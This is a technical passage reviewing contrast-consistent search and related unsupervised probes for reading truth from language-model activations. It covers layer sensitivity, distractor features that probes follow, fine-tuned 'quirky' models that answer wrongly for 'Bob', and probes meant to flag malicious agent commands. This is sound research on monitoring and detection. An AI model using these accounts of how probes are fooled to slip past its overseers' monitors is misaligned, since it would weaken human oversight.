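Training a probe on another layer takes little effort, but can give sharply different results. In *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), a CCS probe for Llama-2-7b, trained on science questions without any supporting statements, was 71% accurate at layer 19 and 34% at layer 22. Swapping the second probe's true and false answers would make it 66% accurate, so much of the difference comes from which answers it labels true. When the training texts included the supporting statements, CCS was 89% accurate at layer 14 and 91% at layer 28.

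Training probes with labels doesn't remove the problem. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained supervised probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on statements of that kind from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, they had an AUROC of about 0 on statements containing "not", meaning they nearly always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes in the middle layers ranked statements correctly with or without "not".

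At layer 7, a direction that reverses its meaning when a sentence contains "not" explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, compared with about 10% for a direction that works with or without "not". By the middle layers, the general direction explained more than the reversing one. The best layer also depends on the task, because truth became readable at later layers for arithmetic than for simple facts. A researcher who tests one layer on one kind of sentence could easily miss these differences.

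The choice of token can matter as much as the choice of layer. In the table above, moving from the answer to the full stop raises mean accuracy on SNLI by 14 points but lowers it on number comparisons by 9. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested the effect of adding text after the answer. In GPT-J's last layer, a full stop made little difference, but "That's right!" made CCS much less accurate. Probes trained with labels were unaffected, so the information was still there. CCS did better eight layers earlier, and in UnifiedQA the extra text made no difference at either layer. Roger suggests that GPT-J's last layer mainly holds what the model needs to predict the next word, which is no longer closely tied to the answer once other text follows.

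### A comparison with Internal Coherence Maximization

The choice of layer also affects a 2025 comparison between CCS and Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a newer unsupervised method that Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*.

ICM doesn't use a probe. It searches for a set of labels that the language model finds easy to predict from one another, and then fine-tunes the model on them. The score of a set of labels D is

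U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigns to each label given all the others. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem both labelled "True", and α sets the balance between the two terms. The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on.

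The three tests ask whether a solution to a maths problem is correct (GSM8K), whether an answer is true (TruthfulQA), and which of two replies is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca):

| Test | CCS | ICM | Fine-tuning on given labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The given labels are the benchmark's own for GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and crowdsourced human judgements for Alpaca.

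The CCS figures are for the best layer and the better orientation, so they are higher than a user without labels should expect. Wen and colleagues report that CCS accuracy varied significantly between layers. The Alpaca result may be no better than guessing. If probes at ten layers independently guessed at random on the 933 test comparisons, the best layer in its better orientation would still be right about 53% of the time.

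Two advantages may partly explain ICM's lead. It fine-tunes the whole model rather than fitting one direction, and it uses the words "True" and "False", whose meanings the model has already learned. Reversing every label therefore usually lowers the score, which largely avoids the orientation problem. When Wen and colleagues started the search from entirely wrong labels on TruthfulQA, accuracy fell only moderately.

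ICM still depends on the model having a prominent concept that matches the task. Wen and colleagues built a test in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model had no information about this preference.

### Prompt wording

Burns and colleagues reported low sensitivity to different phrasings of the same question, but other changes to a prompt have larger effects.

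Farquhar and colleagues tried three prompts on TruthfulQA with Chinchilla. The default prompt gave a question and an answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. The second began by describing a Professor Smith who had been told to interpret each question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths. The third kept the instructions but left out the professor. Both of these prompts made the unsupervised probes more accurate than the default did, especially the top principal component and k-means clustering. The differences were less systematic in the other models they tested.

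They argue that a method that detects knowledge shouldn't depend on whether the prompt asks for literal answers. The instructions could change what the model computes, so a better result might reflect better activations rather than an unstable method. Lin and colleagues had found that the professor text also made written answers more truthful. Even so, someone without labels can't tell which prompt gives the better answers.

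Supervised truth directions also depend on the prompt. Poulis and colleagues found that telling the model to judge whether a statement is correct significantly changed the direction, and could help a probe trained on one factual task work on others. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured the angle between the truth directions found with and without background text in four models. The two directions were nearly at right angles in the early layers, possibly because those layers contain little information about truth, since probes there were usually less accurate. The directions were closest in the middle layers but never coincided. Background text that contradicted what the model had learned moved them further apart than text that agreed with it.

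Even meaningless text can change a probe's output. Schouten and colleagues put a statement before each claim and measured how far it shifted the probability that the claim was true. They then replaced the statement with random letters or an unrelated statement. For CCS probes trained without preceding statements, these replacements typically shifted the probability about as much as the relevant statement did. For probes trained with them, the replacements shifted it roughly half to two-thirds as much as the relevant statement did on the science questions. A simple check is to add irrelevant text to the test questions and count how many answers change.

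Testing on new questions with the same prompt can miss this kind of instability. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied directions meant to measure a model's awareness of being tested. He put the same tasks in 36 combinations of wording and computed each direction as the difference between the mean activations for test-like and ordinary prompts. Directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while those from different wordings averaged 0.37, an angle of about 68°. Changing the wording could also change whether the measured awareness rose or fell with model size.

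These directions concern testing rather than truth, and Noël didn't use CCS. Still, the result is a reason to repeat training with several wordings, not only with more questions. As with CCS and the top principal component, we can't tell from the angle alone how many answers would change.

### Random directions as a baseline

A random direction can be quite accurate. Roger scored CCS probes before training and found that they averaged about 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. As with trained probes, he used the labels to choose the better orientation. Collin Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% removes four-fifths of the errors, and he doubted that random directions would do so well on most models and datasets. Fry and colleagues' average of 63.9% for random directions, mentioned earlier, is lower but far above 50%.

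A simple model shows where such figures can come from. Suppose that the right answers are evenly split between yes and no, that truth shifts the difference between the two halves of each pair by a fixed amount in one direction, and that all other variation is spread evenly over many directions. Let a² be the variance due to truth divided by the rest of the variance. The average accuracy of a random direction, in its better orientation, is then

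½ + arctan(a)/π

If truth accounts for half of the variance, a = 1 and the accuracy is 75%. An accuracy of 63.9% corresponds to about 18% of the variance. A high score for random directions therefore suggests that truth is prominent in the contrast pairs, which makes the dataset easy for CCS.

Random directions are also useful without labels, because they show how often directions agree before any training, once each has been reversed where necessary. If trained probes agree no more often than random directions do, their agreement is no evidence that training found anything.

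### Many directions with similar accuracy

Roger also tested whether CCS finds a unique direction. He trained a probe, then trained another whose direction had to be at right angles to the first, and continued until he had 20. On UnifiedQA, with all datasets combined, the first probe was 92% accurate and the second 91%. Accuracy fell only slightly over all 20. He concluded that there are many truth-like directions, and that finding the one that represents the model's beliefs could be hard.

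Burns questioned this conclusion. If all 20 probes sort the questions the same way, they are interchangeable for answering those questions. For example, suppose every true statement lies at (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one at (−1, −1, …, −1). Each coordinate then separates true from false perfectly, and the coordinate directions are all at right angles, but there is only one distinction to find.

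Another of Roger's experiments is consistent with this. Removing a single direction from the activations, the difference between the means of the true and false statements, reduced both CCS and supervised probes to chance accuracy. In the example above, removing the direction (1, 1, …, 1) would have the same effect. But the experiment doesn't show how often the 20 probes disagreed on individual questions, which is what matters to someone who wants answers.

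When he changed only the seed, CCS found broadly similar directions on datasets where it was accurate. He considered a cosine similarity of 0.4 large in spaces with 1,024 or more dimensions. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03 in absolute value.

### Why stable answers can still be wrong

Repeated training exposes errors that change from run to run, but not errors that every run shares. For example, the exact solution to CCS gives the same answers to COPA each time, and only 53% of them are right.

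A probe can make the same error each time it is trained, as happened in the film-review experiment by Farquhar and colleagues. Their prompt gave Alice's opinions and called her an expert whose answers everyone copies, but they had chosen her opinions at random. The CCS probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and failed to predict whether the review was positive. This time they didn't split into two groups by seed, so a majority vote over the seeds would also have given Alice's answers.

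Removing Alice's opinion from the prompt and training again would change the answers and reveal the problem. But this only works when the error comes from the prompt. If a probe has learned to detect what people commonly believe, it may give the same misconception with every seed and every wording.

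## Checking that the probe tracks truth and not another feature

Neither stable answers nor a low loss can show that a probe tracks truth. A probe can reach the lowest possible CCS loss by tracking any yes-no property of the questions. The best available check is to add a known distracting feature and see whether the probe follows it.

### The loss fits any yes-no property

Farquhar and colleagues proved two theorems about the CCS loss. For the first, take any function h that gives each question a 0 or a 1. It could record whether the right answer is yes, whether the question has an even number of letters, or the result of a coin toss. Now define a probe by

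p⁺ᵢ = h(qᵢ)

p⁻ᵢ = 1 − h(qᵢ)

The theorem states that this probe has the lowest possible loss and that its answers are exactly h. The proof is to substitute these outputs into the two losses and the averaging rule:

L_consistency = [h(qᵢ) − (1 − (1 − h(qᵢ)))]² = [h(qᵢ) − h(qᵢ)]² = 0

L_confidence = [min(h(qᵢ), 1 − h(qᵢ))]² = 0, because one of the two numbers is always 0

p̃(qᵢ) = ½ [h(qᵢ) + (1 − (1 − h(qᵢ)))] = h(qᵢ)

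Neither loss can be negative, so no probe can do better. A set of 600 questions has 2⁶⁰⁰ such functions, and all of them have a loss as low as the truth's.

The second theorem covers real probes, which never output exactly 0 or 1 because σ only approaches those values. For any probe and any set of answers g, there is a new probe that gives the answers g and has the same loss. The new probe replaces each output p with 1 − p in the pairs where the original probe's answer differs from g, and leaves the other pairs unchanged.

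For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 mean yes, and subtracting each from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which means no. The sum changes from 1.1 to 0.9, so the consistency loss stays at 0.01. The output nearest to 0 or 1 is still 0.1 away from it, so the corrected confidence loss also stays at 0.01. The original confidence loss would fall from 0.04 to 0.01, which is why the theorem requires the corrected version. The orientation problem is that reversing all of a probe's answers leaves the loss unchanged. Under the theorem, reversing any subset of them also leaves it unchanged.

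These theorems show that the unwanted probes exist, but not that a linear probe can represent them or that training will find them. If the activations have more dimensions than there are training texts, a linear probe can usually match any mixture of yes and no answers to the training questions with a loss close to zero. Most of those probes would be useless on new questions, but CCS probes often do well on them, so training must favour some features over others. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this preference could depend on the prompt, the model or the optimisation method, and nothing guarantees it will favour truth. Evidence that CCS finds truth therefore has to come from experiments.

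Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that CCS sometimes learns features uncorrelated with truth, and argued that consistency alone can't identify truth.

### Random words

The "Banana" and "Shed" experiment described earlier tests which feature training favours. Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to both prompts in a random half of the contrast pairs and "Shed" to both prompts in the rest. They then scored each probe separately against the review's sentiment and the added word.

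Accuracy on sentiment fell to chance, while the top principal component predicted the word accurately. So did k-means, which sorts the differences between the two halves into two groups. The CCS probes varied by seed, and a substantial number predicted the word perfectly. When plotted, the activations still divided by sentiment, but less prominently than by word.

The methods didn't always find the distractor word. When the task was to identify the topic of a text, the right answer was the most prominent feature in Chinchilla and the word came second. The principal component and k-means did well at finding the right answer in this case, while CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the word. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was also less affected by the word, though some of its CCS probes still followed it.

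### How a probe can follow a word that both halves share

A reader of an online post about these results by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues objected that a probe that detects only the word "Banana" would have a high loss. Both halves of a "Banana" pair end in that word, so the probe would output 1 for both. Its consistency loss would be [1 − (1 − 1)]² = 1, which is higher than the total loss of 0.25 for a probe that always outputs 0.5.

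The reply was that the probe responds to a combination of the word and the label:

| Added word | Label "positive" | Label "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | 0 |
| Shed | 0 | 1 |

Each row adds up to 1, so the loss is 0, and the averaged answer is 1 for "Banana" and 0 for "Shed". This is the probe from the first theorem, with the word as h. It outputs 1 when exactly one of "Banana" and "negative" is present, which is an exclusive or (XOR).

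Subtracting the group means doesn't remove this feature. Half of the "positive" versions have the value 1 and half have 0, so their mean is ½ and subtracting it leaves ½ and −½. The same is true of the "negative" versions.

A linear probe can read an XOR of two features only if the model has computed it and stored it along its own direction. The reader doubted that models do this. The reply was that plots of the activations showed it, and that storing the XOR might be useful to the model because a later layer could then compute any yes-no function of the two features in one linear step. The claim about usefulness is a guess, but *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) cites other evidence that models represent XORs of unrelated features.

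Truth has the same structure in these prompts. The label "positive" is true if the review is positive, and "negative" is true if it isn't. CCS works only because the model stores this combination of review and label, so removing every such combination from the activations would also remove truth.

### Alice's opinions

Questions ending in "Banana" are artificial, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested more natural distractors. In the experiment described earlier, the prompt gave a character named Alice a randomly chosen opinion of each review, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Stating her opinion once was enough for Chinchilla and T5-11B, but T5-FLAN-XXL showed a similarly clear effect only when the prompt repeated it several times.

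These probes may detect only whether two sentiment words match, rather than represent Alice's opinion. The prompt contains a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive" and ends with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative", so a probe that detects only a match would give the same answers as Alice. Farquhar and colleagues note that their results fit this explanation equally well.

The test of an implied opinion avoids this problem because the prompt never gives Alice's view of the text being tested. It contains three worked examples in which Alice chooses between two topics. She is right about an album but wrong about two companies, and the prompt explains that she is an anti-capitalist who avoids the answer "company". Half of the test texts were about companies. The researchers chose each probe's orientation using only the other topics, so a probe that followed Alice would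 be accurate on those topics and wrong about companies.

Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla did this, while k-means and the principal component stayed accurate. But the activations formed four clusters that a probe could have divided either way. The other models didn't show this effect. Probes on T5-FLAN-XXL were accurate on all topics, and probes on T5-11B seemed mainly to detect whether a text was about a company.

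Laurito and colleagues repeated the tests on newer models. On Mistral-7B, random words reduced CCS's accuracy to 53%. Alice's stated opinion reduced it to 56%, but only a few of those probes tracked her opinion. In the other models, her opinion often interfered with the probes, though less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. The implied opinion had no such effect in any of the three models they tried, and CCS remained accurate.

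Farquhar and colleagues also tried and failed to find CCS probes that follow the beliefs of a political group. They wrote statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, but the probes were inconsistent and inaccurate. Most of the researchers still put the chance that their hypothesis was right at 90–95%, and one put it at 75%. So there is good evidence that unsupervised probes follow prominent features, but much less that those features include the beliefs of simulated people.

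### Sentiment in COPA

In these tests, the researchers knew what the distractor was because they had added it. COPA has a distractor that nobody added on purpose. On that dataset, the top direction in the exact solution to CCS seemed to follow sentiment.

Each COPA question describes an event and asks which of two options is the more likely cause or effect. Schouten and Bloem identified the distractor by reading the examples with the most extreme positions along the top direction. Unpleasant options were at one end and pleasant ones at the other:

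| Event | Unpleasant option | Position | Pleasant option | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A host served dinner to his guests | The guests went hungry | 3.2 | The guests were gracious | −2.3 |
| A man cut in front of the narrator in a queue | The narrator confronted him | 2.3 | The narrator smiled at him | −2.9 |

The more plausible effect is the pleasant one in the first example and the unpleasant one in the second. Sorting by sentiment therefore gets one example right and the other wrong, whether pleasant or unpleasant effects are labeled true.

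The model did encode some information about the right answer, but sentiment was more prominent. The second direction was 70% accurate, and the second principal component was 71% accurate. Reading the extreme examples revealed this problem and required no labels.

### Professors, punctuation and politics

Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of distractors in 2026 on Llama 3.1 8B. They compared CCS and the top principal component with prompting methods and with a probe trained on easy labelled examples. In one set of tests, each prompt gave a maths problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the task was to say which was correct. The researchers then changed the prompts in one of three ways, choosing the favoured or altered solution at random:

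| Distractor | Change to the prompt | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A professor is said to agree with one solution | Most methods lost over 10 points |
| Punctuation | One solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Most methods stayed within 5 points |
| Tense | One solution is in the past or future tense | Most methods stayed within 2 points |

They suggest that an authority's opinion is more prominent in the activations than punctuation, which is more prominent than tense. But they inferred this order from the size of the effects, so we can't use it to predict which distractors will matter.

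The other tests used features already present in the data. One dataset, LIAR, contains political statements with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning, which were uncorrelated in the version the researchers used. With a prompt about whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers agreed more with the political labels than with the factual ones. With a prompt about whether it was factually correct, the same was true of every method except ensembles of principal components. A model of this size may not encode whether many of the statements are true, which could explain part of this result, but the answers would still mislead a user who wanted to know the facts.

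The results were similar for comments on news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, almost every method's answers matched the labels for toxicity at least as well as those for explicitness. The exception was a prompting method in which the model repeatedly labels its own examples. In both datasets, the most prominent feature influenced most of the probes more than the wording of the question did.

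### Unbalanced training sets

When every training question has the same right answer, subtracting the group means should also remove the truth signal. Canavan and colleagues tested this by varying the share of correct solutions in a set of maths problems. This time, each prompt contained one solution and asked whether it was correct.

As expected, CCS and the principal component did much worse when all the training solutions were correct. But when all were incorrect, both did about as well as with a balanced set, or better. The researchers found this surprising and didn't explain it. Perhaps some wrong solutions are more obviously wrong than others, which would leave some variation along the truth direction even after the subtraction.

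The second dataset resembles a likely use of these probes, which is to find rare harmful actions among many harmless ones. Each example was a sequence of ten computer commands written mostly by an AI agent. The harmless sequences worked on an assigned task, and the malicious ones also downloaded and ran dummy malware. The training sets were 50%, 99% or 100% harmless.

When 99% or 100% of the training examples were harmless, only the probe trained on easy labelled examples had an AUROC above 0.75. That probe doesn't use these training sets; it was trained on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger. It reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B model, where CCS with a balanced training set reached 0.75.

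In this dataset, a weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the harmless sequences and in none of the malicious ones. If the weaker model's style is recognisable, a probe could partly separate the two groups by style without detecting anything malicious.

### Listing the truth-like features

In 2022, Collin Burns proposed that if only a few features in a model behave like truth, researchers could find all of them and work out which one represents what the model itself knows.

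Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there would be only a few such features. A model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, and each set could be as consistent as the model's own beliefs. Models can also store far more features than they have dimensions, by using directions that are not quite at right angles. Some features might appear only with certain prompts, so a search could miss the one that matters. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge having no solid empirical evidence against the proposal.

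Even a long list of candidate features might be manageable if they disagree on questions people can answer. A well-chosen question can rule out up to half of the candidates, so ten could reduce 1,000 candidates to one. But this fails if two features differ only on questions people can't answer. For example, one feature might represent what is true and another what a well-informed person would believe, and questions with known answers might not separate them.

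It's also unclear what the right feature would be in a model such as Chinchilla, which was trained only to predict text. Such a model may have no beliefs of its own apart from those of the writers it imitates. This matters less to someone who only wants correct answers, but they still have to choose between features that give different answers.

Farquhar and colleagues list three things that would make them more optimistic about consistency-based methods. One is evidence that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from knowledge it simulates. Another is a loss whose logic gives strong reason to expect it to find the model's own knowledge. The third is an objective test of whether that knowledge is among the features found.

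### Removing the distractor by clustering

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distractors before training the probe. Their method, cluster normalisation, averages the activations of the two halves of each contrast pair. One half is true and the other false, so the average should contain little information about which is which, but it keeps whatever the halves share, such as the word "Banana". A clustering algorithm then groups similar averages. Within each group, the researchers subtract the means of the "Yes" and "No" versions separately and rescale the activations.

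The table of outputs for the word probe shows why this can work. In the "Banana" row, the feature is always 1 for "positive" and 0 for "negative". If the clustering algorithm puts all the "Banana" pairs in one group, the feature's mean for each version equals its value in every pair, so subtracting the mean leaves zero. The same happens with "Shed". The truth feature remains because each group still contains both positive and negative reviews.

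On Mistral-7B, the mean accuracies on sentiment were:

| Method | Random words | Alice's stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 56% |
| CCS with cluster normalisation | 77% | 77% |
| Principal component | 51% | 68% |
| Principal component with cluster normalisation | 81% | 69% |
| Supervised ceiling | 94% | 85% |

The method recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to random words, but it barely helped the principal component when the prompt included Alice's opinion. It also didn't reduce sensitivity to the wording of the prompt. Laurito and colleagues state that the method doesn't separate a model's own knowledge from knowledge it simulates.

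Canavan and colleagues later tried cluster normalisation on the maths problems with a professor's opinion and found no appreciable improvement for either CCS or the principal component. The professor's numerical answer differs from problem to problem, so the pairs may not fall into clear groups according to which solution the professor favours, leaving the subtraction nothing to remove. The method seems most useful when the distractor is simple and divides the questions into distinct groups.

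### Ensembles and easy labelled examples

Canavan and colleagues tested two other remedies. The first combines many probes, in the hope that at least some of them track truth. They took 128 or 256 random directions or principal components and combined them one at a time. They added a new probe's scores if it agreed with the current combination on more than half of the training questions, and subtracted them otherwise.

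The second remedy uses labelled examples from an easier task. The researchers either added a supervised loss on those examples to the CCS loss or gave probes with a higher AUROC on the examples more weight in an ensemble.

Both remedies helped only sometimes. Ensembles of principal components were the only methods whose answers about political statements depended more on the facts than on the politics, but no method did well on all the tests. Rescaling the probes in an ensemble so that none dominated made performance worse on the maths problems that included a professor's opinion.

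Majority agreement may fail when the distractor is strong, because if most of the directions partly follow the professor, each new probe is likely to do the same, and combining them strengthens that signal. Easy labelled examples can counteract this only if the direction that works on them also works on the hard questions. The malicious-command results suggest that whether it does depends on the model, since the same easy examples worked much better on the 70B model than on the 8B one.

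### Checking behaviour under negation

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* describes tests of whether an existing CCS probe treats opposite statements consistently, and does not aim to make the probe more accurate. The tests use pairs of statements about social groups, one harmful and one safe. Some pairs differ only by the word "not", while others express opposing views in different words.

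Each statement gets both a "Yes" and a "No", so the probe produces four outputs for each pair. Call them a⁺ and a⁻ for the safe statement, and c⁺ and c⁻ for the harmful one. The first measure is the contradiction index:

CI = a⁺c⁺ + a⁻c⁻

The index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. If the probe gives the "Yes" and "No" versions 0.92 and 0.08 for the safe statement, and 0.14 and 0.86 for the harmful one, the index is 0.92 × 0.14 + 0.08 × 0.86 = 0.198. If it instead gives the two "Yes" versions 0.85 and 0.88, and the "No" versions 0.15 and 0.12, the index rises to 0.766.

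The second measure is polar consistency:

PC = ½ [(a⁺ − c⁻)² + (a⁻ − c⁺)²] × sign(a⁺ − c⁺) × sign(c⁻ − a⁻)

If the probe accepts the safe statement, it should reject the harmful one, so a⁺ should be close to c⁻ and a⁻ close to c⁺, which makes the squared differences small. The signs make the result negative if the probe prefers one statement when the answer is "Yes" and the other when it is "No". In the first example, PC is 0.0036.

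As a control, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this changed PC by 0.274 and CI by 0.322 on average. The difference between the negated and reworded pairs was much smaller (0.030 for PC and 0.073 for CI). The probes were therefore responding to the meaning of "not" and not just to an extra word. But these averages include only layers where the probe was at least 62.5% accurate, and finding those layers requires labels.

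These tests can expose a probe that contradicts itself, but a consistent probe can pass them without tracking truth. The labels in this study record whether a statement is harmful, so a probe that detects hostility towards a group would score perfectly. A probe that consistently prefers the harmful statement also scores as well as one that consistently prefers the safe one, so the tests don't determine the probe's orientation.

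### Models trained to give wrong answers

The more encouraging results come from models whose errors were designed by researchers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes 96 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 datasets. These quirky models, mentioned earlier, answer correctly for "Alice" and make systematic errors for "Bob". In addition problems, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. When asked whether a city is the capital of its region, he says yes if it is the largest city there.

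The main test was to train a probe on prompts with Alice and apply it to prompts with Bob, where the model's written answers are often wrong. A probe that follows the written answer would then make Bob's errors, while one that follows truth would not. The researchers measured the share of the AUROC gap that each probe recovered:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a supervised probe trained and tested with Alice. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained with Bob to predict his answers, but scored against the right answers. On average, the ceiling was 0.89 and the floor was 0.53.

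The researchers also ran a harder version, training on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and testing on the hardest quarter of Bob's. For the unsupervised probes, they then tried training on all the questions. The table shows the average share of the gap recovered by probes that used contrast pairs:

| Probe | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones | All questions to Bob's hard ones |
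|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (supervised) | 89% | 75% | not applicable |
| Difference in means (supervised) | 85% | 72% | not applicable |
| CCS | 66% | 54% | 15% |
| Principal component | 66% | 54% | 36% |

The best probe therefore reached an AUROC of about 0.85 on Bob's prompts, and the unsupervised probes reached about 0.77. The activations still contained information about the right answer when the model gave a wrong one, and both kinds of probe could find much of it.

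But the unsupervised probes did best when trained on selected data. An unsupervised probe doesn't need labels, so it can be trained on every question, including the ones nobody can answer. CCS trained this way recovered only 15% of the gap, and the researchers concluded that these methods don't benefit directly from being unsupervised. One possible reason is that the full set of questions contains both names, which could distract a probe in the same way as "Banana" and "Shed".

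Varying the prompts' wording had a similar effect. In the easy-to-hard test on Mistral 7B, CCS recovered 67% of the gap when every prompt used the same template and none of it when the prompts used a mixture of ten or more templates. The supervised probe on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. Ending all the varied prompts with the same question about factual correctness raised CCS to 52%.

The advantage of CCS and the principal component was that they rarely switched to following Bob's answers, so a probe that worked well with Alice usually worked with Bob too. Supervised probes at later layers sometimes tracked the model's written answer, and users had to choose an earlier layer to avoid this.

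In some respects, these models are an easier test for a probe than a real model would be. Their fine-tuning rewarded correct answers in every prompt with Alice, which may have made truth more prominent, and Bob's errors follow simple rules. A model that has learned a popular misconception may have no equivalent of the Alice prompts, where training rewarded the correct answer.

### A distractor test

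The experiments suggest a check that anyone can run on their own questions:

1. Choose a plausible distractor, such as a stated opinion about the answer. Assign its two values at random, so that it is unrelated to the right answers, and add the same value to both halves of each contrast pair.
2. Train the probe with and without the distractor, using the same questions, layer and settings.
3. Count how often the probe's answers match the distractor on new questions that also contain it, reversing all the answers if they match less than half the time. This requires no labels. With 400 test questions, a probe that ignores the distractor should match it on more than about 55% of them only one time in 20.
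4. If some questions have trustworthy labels, calculate accuracy separately for those where the distractor agrees with the right answer and those where it doesn't.
5. Repeat the test with a stronger distractor, for example by stating the opinion two, three and five times, and record when the probe starts to follow it.

The fourth step distinguishes a probe that follows the distractor from one that is just weak. Suppose the distractor agrees with the right answer on half the questions and the probe is 60% accurate overall. If the probe is right on all the questions where the distractor agrees with the right answer and on 20% of the others, it is mostly following the distractor. If it is right on 60% of each group, it is unaffected by the distractor but still doesn't predict truth well.

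The same comparison works for features already in the data, such as sentiment, length or political leaning, if someone can label the texts for them. Reading the examples with the most extreme scores, as Schouten and Bloem did with COPA, can suggest which features to test. Passing rules out only the features tested, so the probe could still be tracking one that nobody thought of.

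## Turning the probe's outputs into a confidence score

Even a probe that passes these tests gets some questions wrong, so a filter needs a score that tends to be lower for the wrong answers. There are several ways to turn a CCS probe's two outputs, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", into one score, and the choice matters most when the outputs contradict each other.

### Four candidate scores

Byun and Baker defined the first three of these scores in *Filtering Out Unreliable Language Model Outputs Using Contrast-Consistent Search*, a 2023 student project at Stanford. The fourth uses the retraining check described earlier, again with the answers reversed for any probe that has the opposite orientation.

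Larger output = max(p⁺, p⁻)

Gap = |p⁺ − p⁻|

Model agreement = 1 if the probe and the model give the same answer, and 0 if they don't

Seed agreement = the share of probes, trained from different seeds, that give the majority answer

The model's own answer is the version of the question to which it assigns the higher score.

The gap is the same score, up to a factor of two, as the distance of the probe's averaged probability from 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from the average gives

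p̃ − ½ = ½ [p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)] − ½ = ½ (p⁺ − p⁻)

and therefore

|p⁺ − p⁻| = 2 |p̃ − ½|

Doubling every score doesn't change the order, so both scores rank the answers identically. A cut-off of 0.4 on the gap accepts the same answers as a cut-off of 0.2 on the distance.

The table applies the scores to four pairs of outputs. Model agreement and seed agreement can't be computed from a pair alone, so we assume that the model answers yes to all four questions and that the majority answers get 5, 3, 3 and 4 votes, respectively, from five retrained probes.

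| Outputs (p⁺, p⁻) | Average p̃ | Larger output | Gap | Model agreement | Seed agreement | Sum minus one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | tie | 60% | 0.8 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | tie | 60% | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.2) | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 80% | −0.2 |

The second pair is a contradiction, because the probe gives both "Yes" and "No" a high probability of being true. Its larger output is 0.9, the same as the first pair's. A filter that requires the larger output to be at least 0.8 would therefore accept the contradiction and discard the fourth pair, which at least favours one answer. Ranking the pairs by the gap instead puts the fourth pair second and the contradiction last.

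### Contradiction and indecision

The gap has a blind spot of its own. It is 0 for both (0.9, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5), although the first probe output is a contradiction and the second is merely undecided. The sum of the outputs minus one separates them:

s = p⁺ + p⁻ − 1

The value of s is 0.8 for the contradiction and 0 for the undecided pair. A negative value means the probe leans towards calling both versions false. The consistency loss for a question is exactly s², so training already computes s.

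However, s can't replace the gap, because it is also 0 for (0.9, 0.1). The two are most useful together, because s can differ between pairs with the same gap. For example, (0.9, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.3) both have a gap of 0.4, but s is 0.4 for the first and 0 for the second. A filter could prefer the second pair, though whether that removes more wrong answers would have to be measured.

The larger output mixes the two quantities:

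max(p⁺, p⁻) = ½ (1 + gap + s)

For the same gap, the larger output is therefore higher when both versions look true and lower when both look false. This makes it depend on the probe's orientation. Reversing the signs of θ and b turns (0.9, 0.9) into (0.1, 0.1). The larger output falls from 0.9 to 0.1, which moves the contradiction from joint first place in the table to last, while the gap stays the same. If the two outputs always added up to 1, s would be 0 and both scores would give the same ranking.

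Contradictions can arise even when the two halves of a pair are far apart in the activations. Fry and colleagues explain that σ is nearly flat far from zero, so a pair whose midpoint is far from zero along θ gets two similar outputs. Halves at 1 and −1 give outputs of 0.73 and 0.27, a gap of 0.46. Halves at 6 and 4 are just as far apart but give 0.998 and 0.982, a gap of less than 0.02.

This suggests another score, the distance between the halves before applying σ, |θ·(φ̃(x⁺ᵢ) − φ̃(x⁻ᵢ))|. The sign of the difference inside the absolute value already determines the probe's answer. But this score would be 2 for both of those pairs, even though one of them is a contradiction.

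### Why the outputs aren't calibrated

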